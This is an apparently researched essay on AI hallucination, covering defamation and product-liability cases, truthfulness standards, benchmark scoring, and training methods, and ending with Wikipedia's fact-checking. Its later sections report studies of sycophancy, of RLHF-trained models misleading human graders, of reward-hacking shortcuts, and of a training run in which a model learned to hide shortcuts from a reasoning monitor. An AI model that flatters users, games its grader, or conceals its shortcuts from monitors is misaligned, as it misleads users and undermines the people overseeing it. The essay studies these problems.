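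The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the case so weak that it teaches little. Still, Goldman noted that if a general warning is enough to defeat a claim, there will be no successful claims of this kind. Comparing OpenAI with the standards of its industry is also generous to OpenAI, which largely sets those standards. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, added that the argument from warnings will weaken as people come to rely on chatbots at work. OpenAI won partly because a sensible reader would not have believed its product, and a company that wants to sell a reliable source of information can't be entirely comfortable with that defence. (Wikipedia also warns readers that it does not guarantee its articles are valid.)

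Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a much stronger case. Customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the state attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), the company's executives tried and failed to correct the claim with Google's own tools before they sued. According to the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, cited numerous sources, none of which contained the accusation. One customer cancelled a contract worth $150,000. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million.

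Most of the reasons Walters lost don't apply to Wolf River. It does not appear to be a public figure, its customers believed what they read, and it can point to lost contracts. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it. That ruling decided only where the case would be heard.

Courts have let other claims against Google proceed. In July 2026 Google lost a bid to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported. In September a judge in Illinois let part of a suit by James Keene go ahead. Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative, alleges that an AI Overview in May 2025 described him as serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit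 Against Google* (2026) says that, according to the complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If this is true, the summary gave the claim an encyclopedia's authority, although the encyclopedia's editors had never written it and could not correct it.

Most of these cases may never reach a verdict. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* quotes Nina Brown, a professor of media law, who expects companies to settle whenever they look likely to lose, since a verdict against one of them could prompt many other claims. If she is right, judges will mostly rule on weak cases like Walters's, and the published decisions will make developers look safer from liability than they are. Settlements still cost money, which gives companies some incentive to be accurate, but they set no precedent for other companies and victims.

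### The German rulings

German courts have gone further, though mostly in urgent proceedings that don't finally settle a case. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating AI Overviews that associated two publishers with fraud and subscription traps. None of the linked pages contained the accusation. The court held Google directly liable, treating the overview as Google's own statement, newly composed from other people's material. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but this theory of liability unusual.

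Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. As Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, the judges answered that the overview made sense on its own and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. This is similar to the tribunal's answer to Air Canada and very different from the Georgia court's treatment of warnings. The difference may be partly due to the readers involved, since Riehl was a journalist who already had doubts, while the Munich court considered anyone who might search for the publishers. Google announced an appeal but then reportedly settled.

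In September the regional court in Aachen followed Munich's reasoning in a case about a false answer built from true facts. A professor of neuroradiology had left his post as a chief physician in June. When people searched for the reason, Google's AI Mode told them about criminal proceedings that were real but concerned another former professor. The doctor explained the mix-up to Google in late August, but in mid-September Google declined to act. The court then banned three versions of the answer, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It said that Google could have compared the answer with the source pages, and that even entering the doctor's objections into its own AI would have exposed the mistake. The court issued the order before hearing from Google, which can still challenge it.

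A Berlin court took the opposite view in June. It regarded AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. But that case was a trademark dispute about cheaper imitations of perfumes, and the summary accurately repeated what other websites said. The three rulings may be compatible if Google is directly responsible only for what its model adds, though no higher court has yet said so.

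### When the user has to check

Courts have been far less forgiving of lawyers who rely on chatbots. In 2023 a judge fined two New York lawyers over cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge wrote that there was nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, under Rule 11 of the federal rules, that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. One of the lawyers had found the cases with ChatGPT and written the filing, and the other had signed it without reading them. Both stood by the cases after opposing counsel said they couldn't find them. OpenAI was not a party and paid nothing.

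Such penalties have not stopped the practice. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court cases around the world that involved material invented by AI. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. The court declined to award anything to the opposing lawyers, who had apparently not noticed the fabrications until it raised them. A federal judge in Alabama went further that summer by removing three lawyers from a case, reasoning that there would be fewer cases of fabricated citations if fines and embarrassment worked.

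Moffatt, who had no special knowledge of the airline's rules and was asking the party that made them, could trust the chatbot without checking. These lawyers had to check because they were vouching for the cases to a judge, were paid to know how to look them up, and could have done so in minutes. Sparrow and Flenady's idea that communities decide who may vouch for a machine is already routine in court, where a signature makes the lawyer answerable for the chatbot's work. This is a limited way to improve accuracy because it punishes the person who passed the error on and gives the developer little reason to prevent the next one.

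### Suing over the product instead

On October 14, 2026, eight American states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. The states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading users about how safe ChatGPT is, and of creating a public nuisance.

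The main false statements alleged in these suits are OpenAI's own. The states have to show that the company sold ChatGPT as safer than it was, which is a familiar kind of claim against a company. They do not have to prove that a chatbot can assert anything or that a particular answer defamed somebody. They want financial penalties, damages and orders forcing changes to how ChatGPT works (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, that it has introduced protections for younger users, and that it wants to work with the states on realistic rules for the industry (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*). The allegations were still unproven in early December, when Taylor, Friedman and Matelis observed in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026) that the states had not waited for federal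 rules on AI.

Another route is to treat the chatbot as a defective product. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) describes an October filing in a Florida federal court in which the company made that argument against three suits over a mass shooting.

In the European Union that argument will soon be much harder to make. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses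 or damage to a reputation, so it would not have helped Walters.

The directive's introduction also says that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken this approach in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice had nothing to do with the paper as a physical object.

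Whether the directive covers a chatbot's false answer is therefore uncertain. If a chatbot told someone to leave horseradish on for five hours, the developer would argue that the sentence is information, like the newspaper column. The injured user would argue that the defect is in the program, which is a product, as it would be if medical software miscalculated a dose. The user's argument seems better to the extent that the program regularly produces such answers and a safer design was available, but national courts will have to decide.

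Many losses will fall outside the directive. Klaus Elmfelt, a Danish man, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in November 2026. According to Proto Thema's *ChatGPT*, Elmfelt says ChatGPT assured him that Danish law allowed a tenant to withhold rent without risking eviction, and drafted the letter to his landlord. He was evicted after three months of not paying. His claims are unproven, but even if they are true, much of his loss is the kind of financial harm the directive excludes.

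### A legal duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a broader remedy for what they call careless speech, meaning answers that are plausible and confident but contain small inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. One wrong treaty date does almost no harm, but millions of such errors, in answers that people copy into homework, articles and other databases, could gradually degrade what a society knows. Defamation law cannot deal with this harm because no identifiable person has a complaint.

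They looked for an existing duty in European law but found only limited ones for particular sectors, so they argued by analogy. Universities, schools, archives and libraries have duties connected with truth because people depend on them for knowledge, and language models increasingly serve the same purpose. Their argument also drew on a 2013 ruling by Germany's highest civil court that Google could be liable for autocomplete suggestions that linked a businessman's name to Scientology and fraud. The ruling showed that a company may have to answer for words its software puts together, although Google became responsible only once it knew of the problem. They concluded that providers should have a duty to reduce careless speech and to align their models with truth through open and democratic processes.

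One objection to this duty is that somebody has to decide what is true. A government with that power could use it against claims it dislikes, and experts disagree on many questions in history or medicine. An open process is meant to answer this objection, but democratic procedures can also settle on a popular mistake. The danger is smaller if the duty covers only matters that a competent reference work would treat as settled.

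A duty of this kind could also make models less useful. If a developer is liable for false answers but not for refusals, the easiest way to comply is to make the model refuse more often. Frost-Arnold's warning about penalties that silence true speech would then apply to chatbots, although a chatbot would not feel the loss and its users might not know what they had missed. A general duty of truth would also face a legal challenge in the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals in 2012, though it is unsettled whether a model's output has the same protection as a person's speech.

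A weaker objection is that a legal duty to be accurate may be unfair to developers, since people have no such general duty. But a person who misremembers a date misleads a few friends, while one fault in a popular model can mislead many people, and the developer may be the only party able to fix it. A duty to take reasonable care with the whole system would meet several of these objections better than a penalty for each false sentence. It would still need a definition of reasonable care, which Walters failed to provide.

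### Standards and outside checks

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, distinguishes honesty, which means saying what one believes, from truthfulness, which means not saying false things. Under a standard of truthfulness, investigators only have to compare a model's statements with the facts, without finding out what it believes and intends, as a standard based on lying would require. Since no system can avoid every mistake, the paper proposes that models should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such.

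Under this standard, a wrong date taken from a source that everyone trusted would probably be excusable, but a wrong date stated confidently for an obscure treaty might not be. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had usable internal signals of which answers were unreliable, and answering confidently despite such a signal seems negligent.

Evans and colleagues imagine two kinds of institution to apply the standard. One would test and certify systems before release, and the other would judge disputed statements afterwards, somewhat as a court or a newspaper's complaints body does. They think society could reasonably hold machines to a stricter standard than people, because enforcing it on people would be intrusive and difficult. They also warn that whoever controlled these institutions could use them for censorship or propaganda.

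A framework from Google DeepMind in March 2026 asks for more than true statements. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, are concerned with systems that search, judge evidence and publish conclusions with little human supervision. They want such systems to have three properties:

- Demonstrable competence, which means passing agreed thresholds in each field before wide release, under the supervision of experts. A competent system should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. It should also keep its knowledge consistent as the world changes. If it learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should revise what it says about the views of the Catholic Church.
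- Falsifiability, which here means that others can examine a claim and show it to be wrong. On request, the system should give its evidence, the tools it used, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would make its conclusion fail.
- Epistemically virtuous behaviour, such as avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its claims when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues judge this by what the system reliably does, regardless of its internal states.

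Falsifiability is currently the hardest demand to meet. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may be a plausible story about an answer it had already reached. An auditor learns little from such an account about where the answer came from. Detailed explanations can even backfire, since people sometimes trust a system more merely because it has given one.

Marchal and colleagues also propose agent credentials, which are cryptographically protected identity markers. A credential could state who developed and owns a system, which version of the model it runs and what data the developer mainly trained it on. Combined with signed records of each step, it would let someone trace a claim through several programs to the one that introduced a mistake. They admit that such records could expose users to surveillance. And a credential proves only where a statement came from,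 so an authenticated model can still give the wrong date.

Knowing the version matters because a track record applies to only one model. Marchal and colleagues suggest that developers could publicly log significant updates and retract outputs that turn out to be false. An outside tester could add an error record for each version, broken down by subject. For example, if a version gets at least 1% of treaty dates wrong, its chance of answering 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result would be good evidence that its error rate on such questions is below 1%. It would not be evidence about the version's accuracy on medical questions, and it would be worthless if the developer had trained the model on the test questions.

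A record like this could also help in court. Walters could not say what a careful publisher would have done, but a later plaintiff might show that a company's model invented accusations several times as often as its competitors' models, and that the company knew it.

Parts of this already exist. Developers commonly publish test results with a new model, and outside firms run their own tests, though the test questions may not resemble what users ask. Some companies also mark generated images and text with hidden signals, such as Google's SynthID, which show that a machine made something but not whether it is accurate. The certifying and judging bodies that Evans and colleagues described remain proposals, as do agent credentials for ordinary chatbots, public thresholds for factual error, and routine retraction. A newspaper can print a correction where its readers will see it, but when a developer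 fixes a chatbot's mistake, the people who already received the wrong answer are usually not told.

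## Training a model to be accurate when it has no stake

A developer can't fine a language model or threaten its career, but can change what the model tends to say. Suppose that in training, a developer asks a model ten times for the year of a minor treaty from the 1890s. Two answers are right, five are wrong, and three are "I don't know". A grader scores each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. Researchers call these scores rewards, but they only determine the direction of the adjustment, and the model doesn't have to want or enjoy them.

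Repeating one question would mostly teach the model one date. Over many thousands of questions, the adjustments also affect how the model handles questions it has never seen, including whether it gives a date when it has little information. When a user later asks about a different treaty, nobody scores the answer, and the model loses nothing if the year is wrong. Its accuracy comes from scores that graders gave in the past, whereas a newsletter writer who stays honest to keep her readers is protecting her future income.

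### Honesty as a habit

People can be honest without a present stake too. Suppose the colleague from Reykjavik had parents who praised her for admitting mistakes and punished her for lying. Forty years later, she tells a stranger that she isn't sure of a date, without considering whether she could get away with bluffing. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues in roughly this way, becoming just by doing just acts. Few people would trust her less for being honest out of habit, and some might trust her more, because someone who calculates whether each lie would benefit them may eventually find one that does.

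But she also understands her habit. She can explain why bluffing is wrong, catch herself doing it, and stay honest in situations her parents never imagined. A model may have learned something much narrower, and developers have to test how far the tendency extends. She also kept learning as an adult, because people sometimes caught her bluffing and she was embarrassed, whereas an ordinary model stops learning when its training stops.

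If parents punish only the lies they discover, a child may learn either to be honest or to lie carefully, and the parents may not be able to tell which. Marchal and colleagues judge a system by what it reliably does, so they don't have to ask whether a model can have virtues. But they can judge only the behaviour that somebody checks, so they have the same problem as the parents.

### Why models guess

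Researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such answers to both stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Even if every sentence in that text were true, a model that predicted it well would still produce some false ones. The proof of this compares producing true statements with recognising them. In the recognition test, half the statements are true and half are plausible but false, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. The share of the model's own statements that are false is then at least about twice the share of test statements it misjudges,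 minus some corrections that are usually small. If somebody's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can only guess, so it will misjudge about half the test statements about that birthday. Twice a half is one, so nearly every date it produces for that person will be wrong, as we would expect when there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.

Kalai and colleagues estimate the share of birthdays missing from the training text using Alan Turing's idea that the proportion of items appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but it didn't allow for answers such as "I don't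 know".

A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, provided the list was right. It would also be a terrible predictor of text, because people seldom write down that they don't know a stranger's birthday. Some false statements are therefore inevitable for a model that only imitates text, but further training can move it away from imitation. (Not every mistake comes from a missing fact. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, while a related model that first spelled out the word got the right answer, 1.)

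The second stage could teach a model to decline, but the tests developers use to compare their models mostly reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance is better than declining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that knows just as much but declines when unsure.

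The same scores have a similar effect when developers use them in training. The ten attempts at the treaty question average 0.2. The two right answers score above that average and become more likely. The five wrong years and the three admissions of ignorance fall equally far below it, so the scores don't teach the model that inventing a year is worse than declining.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions should state a confidence target, t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. If the chance that an answer is right is p, then:

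expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with 20% confidence would expect 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2, so it does better to decline. With 90% confidence the expected score is 0.6, so it does better to answer. The rule therefore doesn't encourage excessive refusals, whereas a legal penalty for false answers might.

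With a penalty of 3, the ten attempts at the treaty question average −1.3. The three admissions of ignorance now score above the average, so training makes them more likely and makes only the invented years less likely.

Some exams for people have used similar penalties. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That corresponds to a target of 20%, so blind guessing gained nothing on average. The right target depends on the use. A guess with a 20% chance of being right may be welcome in a crossword but should not be in an encyclopedia entry. If the instructions state the target, one model can serve both uses, and a tester can check whether it answers and declines when it should as the target changes. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main tests because they think a few separate tests for hallucination will not outweigh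 the many popular ones that reward guessing.

The mathematics is sound, but the claim about developers is less certain. Listing what popular tests reward doesn't show how much those tests have shaped any particular model, and a developer can train with one scoring rule and report results under another. Still, a company that advertises its test scores has an obvious reason to keep them high. Even if the model can search the web, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing.

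### Scoring the model's confidence

With a confidence target, the model only decides whether to answer. A grader can also have the model state a probability and score that. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. A forecaster who states a probability q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't.

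Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right. If a model outputs 20% as its confidence, its penalty is 0.64 a fifth of the time, when the answer is right, and 0.04 otherwise, for an average of 0.16. The average penalty is about 0.65 if it outputs 90% and 0.20 if it outputs 0%. Any figure other than 20% gives a higher average penalty.

Under this rule alone, a model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence, and receive no penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) fixes this by giving a point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If a model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is correct. An answer with a 20% chance has an expected reward of 0.04 and one with a 60% chance has 0.36, so the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be correct.

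They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that required it to combine facts from several documents. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and 0.03 with the combined reward. Accuracy stayed about the same, at just over 60%. Calibration also improved on kinds of question absent from the training, though by less. The unreliable expressions of confidence that Magnus complained about may therefore come partly from the choice of reward.

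*TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025) used a simpler scheme that gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. Across four tests, this reduced hallucination by 28.9% compared with rewards based only on whether an answer was right or wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu et al., December 2025) reported that a small model trained this way on mathematics was also well calibrated on factual questions. Its calibration was comparable to that of much larger models, although it answered far fewer of the questions correctly.

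These results are encouraging because they show that a model can learn when to doubt an answer without having anything to lose. But they come from fairly small models and from questions with an answer key. If the key has the wrong year for a treaty, the procedure will reward the model for being confident in the wrong year.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always declined to answer would score 0. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13 points.

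The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". This is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, not the share of all answers that are wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%. Together with its score of 13 points, this implies that it got about 54% of all questions right and 41% wrong, and rarely declined to answer.

The rate now varies widely among leading models. In late October 2026, around the time Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

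Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 hard questions correctly. The first has a rate of 59%, so it gives wrong answers to 236 of the remaining 400 and declines 164. The second has a rate of 4%, so it gives 16 wrong answers and declines 384. When the first model gives an answer, it is right 72% of the time, compared with 97% for the second. The second model's answers are therefore far better evidence, but its users get no answer more than twice as often.

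Models differ in how much they know, so the rate alone is a poor guide. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* shows that MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate at one point, 1%. A model that declines nearly everything it can't answer may still know very little. On the same page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 67%, but an index score of only 43. The difference implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrong, so it guessed on nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon is more impressive than either because it combined a low rate with the best overall score on the test when it appeared.

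Figures from different months may not be comparable, because Artificial Analysis has updated the test. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gave Argon's rate as 15% at launch, before the update, and its later rate was 4%. The questions are also deliberately hard. All of these models are much less likely to guess on an easier question, such as when Iceland became a republic.

AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in the firm's main index, so developers that want to rank high on it now have some reason to discourage guessing. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended. Developers keep most details of their training private, so we can't be sure that the penalty caused the low rates at Google, but the gap between 4% and 59% makes it hard to argue that leading models have to guess as often as some do.

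### Answers that please the grader

Accuracy is easiest to train on right-or-wrong questions, because the grader has an answer key. Many requests have no answer key, such as those for a summary of a dispute or advice about a quarrel, so people or other models grade the answers by how good they seem. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that this kind of feedback should improve how well a model fits into a conversation before it improves the model's factual accuracy. If graders are more likely to approve of agreement than of correction, training will produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear.

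In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users presumably meant each thumbs-up as a comment on one answer, but training on their ratings taught the model to agree with people in general.

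In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair it. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, so a developer that trained a model on those ratings would be rewarding flattery.

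Sycophancy about facts is easier to score. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered recent competition theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Someone who is given a proof of a false theorem is worse off than someone who is given an obvious mistake. Newer models are much stronger at mathematics and may do better.

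However, a model is sometimes right to change its answer when a user objects. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) found that three models from 2024 gave way to users in 58% of cases. The new answer was right in about 44% of all cases and wrong in about 15%. A model that never gave way would have avoided those errors but also missed the corrections. Models should give way to evidence rather than insistence, but this is harder to measure than how often they give way.

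Current models are difficult to compare because developers often choose their own measures. *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, a review of the documents Google published with Argon, criticises Google for switching its comparison between two older models so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November review of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. That is one reviewer's impression, but it is the sort of fault one would expect from this training.

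Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval and then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. Nobody had asked for misleading answers, but graders couldn't detect certain errors in the time available, so the training rewarded answers with those errors as well as correct ones. Training may therefore be one cause of readers' misplaced confidence in chatbots.

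Letting a grader read more of the model's work doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have other programs read it, to catch shortcuts. A shortcut is a way to get a good score without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning.

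Vincent Cheng (2026) quoted the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If actual shortcuts increased at the same rate as the suspicious features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

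The developers in this case punished the model for admitting what it had done. The result comes from one small run that Google did not use for any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others, but the comparison run is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Google avoids using the programs that monitor a model's reasoning as a source of rewards, so that the reasoning stays useful for finding misbehaviour, even though this gives up an obvious way to punish shortcuts.

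Human reputation has the same weakness, because it also rewards people for seeming right, as in Hardin's example of entertaining teachers. But a person's reputation can change years later, when the facts emerge. If archival records show that a historian's confident claim about a treaty was false, colleagues may think less of the historian from then on. A model's grader usually gives a score within minutes, and a mistake discovered a year later has no effect on the model unless its developer collects the correction and trains on it.

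Developers have some advantages over the historian's colleagues. They can ask the same model thousands of questions, plant errors to see whether it notices them, and hide the answer key from it. In some fields they can also grade its answers against later events. Turtel and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model to forecast events and scored its probabilities against the actual outcomes. Flattering the user or sounding authoritative doesn't affect that score. No future event will settle the date of an old treaty, so a grader has to check it against the documents.

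## How encyclopedias become reliable

Encyclopedias routinely check facts against documents. Encyclopædia Britannica, first published in 1768, pays people to do this. Wikipedia, launched in 2001, leaves it mostly to volunteers, many of whom use pseudonyms and have no training in the subject. Most readers would look up a treaty in either without worrying much, although the incentives that make Britannica's writers careful hardly apply to Wikipedia's.

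### Paid experts and unpaid volunteers

Britannica asks experts to write its articles. Its own staff then edit them, check the experts' facts, and investigate mistakes that readers report. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006), which defends this method against critics, mentions thousands of contributors and advisers, who have included more than 110 Nobel laureates. Nearly everyone involved has a reputation to lose, including the historian who signed the entry and the company, whose name is more than two centuries old.

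A Wikipedia volunteer usually has much less to lose. Readers rarely look up who wrote a sentence, and someone who loses an account for adding false dates can open another in minutes. Established editors do care about their standing. Stanford FSI's *Inauthentic Editing* describes a hierarchy in which people gain privileges as they spend more time editing, and only experienced editors can lock an article. But newcomers have no privileges to lose, and an honest mistake rarely has consequences for the person who made it. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* that no individual contributor is accountable for the accuracy of any particular claim. If Wikipedia is accurate anyway, it must be mostly because of what other people do to a sentence after somebody adds it.

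### What happens to a false sentence

Suppose someone without an account opens an article on the English Wikipedia and changes the year of a minor treaty from 1894 to 1896.

The first checks are automatic. Volunteers write edit filters, rules that can block a change, warn the person making it, or label it for review. These filters are good at catching someone who deletes a whole page or types a row of obscenities. A program called ClueBot NG scores new edits by how much they resemble past vandalism and undoes the highest-scoring ones within seconds. Its operators set it cautiously, because undoing good edits drives newcomers away. A changed digit will probably get through, because it looks just like an honest correction.

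Recent-changes patrollers come next. They are volunteers who watch a live list of edits, and many use software such as Huggle, which shows them suspicious edits first and lets them undo one with a click. Patrollers know to be suspicious when a newcomer changes a year without explanation, but a patroller may spend only a few seconds on the edit and has probably never heard of the treaty.

Registered users can also keep a watchlist of articles they care about and see every change to them. This is often the first check by somebody who knows the subject. If an edit changes a date, the person who wrote most of the article may remember the original or own the book it came from. But many obscure articles have no active watchers.

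Anyone who notices the false year can restore the earlier version, because the site keeps every version. This usually takes less effort than the vandalism did, which gives defenders an advantage they lack on most of the internet. In *Editors, sources and the go back button*, Avieson credits Wikipedia's editorial structure with keeping out false health claims during the Covid-19 pandemic, when Facebook, YouTube and Twitter struggled to contain them.

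If the newcomer puts 1896 back, the two sides are supposed to stop and argue on the article's talk page. Anyone who undoes other people's work on one page more than three times in 24 hours risks a block. Whoever wants a claim in the article has to produce a source for it. Other editors can join in, and they are meant to go by the sources and the site's policies rather than count votes.

If the quarrel continues, an administrator (an experienced volunteer chosen by other editors) can protect the page. The mildest common form prevents edits from people without an account and from accounts that are less than four days old or have fewer than ten edits. A stricter form requires an account to be at least 30 days old and have at least 500 edits. Administrators can also block the offender, and an elected Arbitration Committee can ban persistent troublemakers from a subject or from the whole site.

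The Portuguese Wikipedia went further in October 2020, when it stopped accepting edits from people without an account. According to *Ban on IPs on ptwiki, paid editing for Tatarstan, IP masking* (2020), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper The Signpost, these people committed 85% of the edition's vandalism, and the anti-vandalism tool Huggle and dozens of filters could no longer keep up. That figure doesn't show what share of their edits were vandalism, so the ban may also have blocked many honest corrections.

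### Rules for people who can't check each other's credentials

Two strangers who disagree about a treaty can't prove to each other that they are historians, and Wikipedia's rules mostly don't require them to. Under the rule on verifiability, readers must be able to check a claim in a reliable published source. Stanford FSI summarises this as "cite everything", but the policy requires citations only for quotations and for claims that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge, so many sentences have none. The rule against original research forbids editors from adding their own discoveries or combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states.

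The rules on conflicts of interest strongly discourage people from writing about themselves, and anyone paid to edit must say so. These rules are harder to enforce, because a company's publicist can use a pseudonym and not mention the job.

These rules let editors check whether a good book gives 1894 instead of asking who Alice is. The book's author and publisher have reputations to protect, so personal stakes do contribute to Wikipedia's accuracy, though largely through people who have never edited it.

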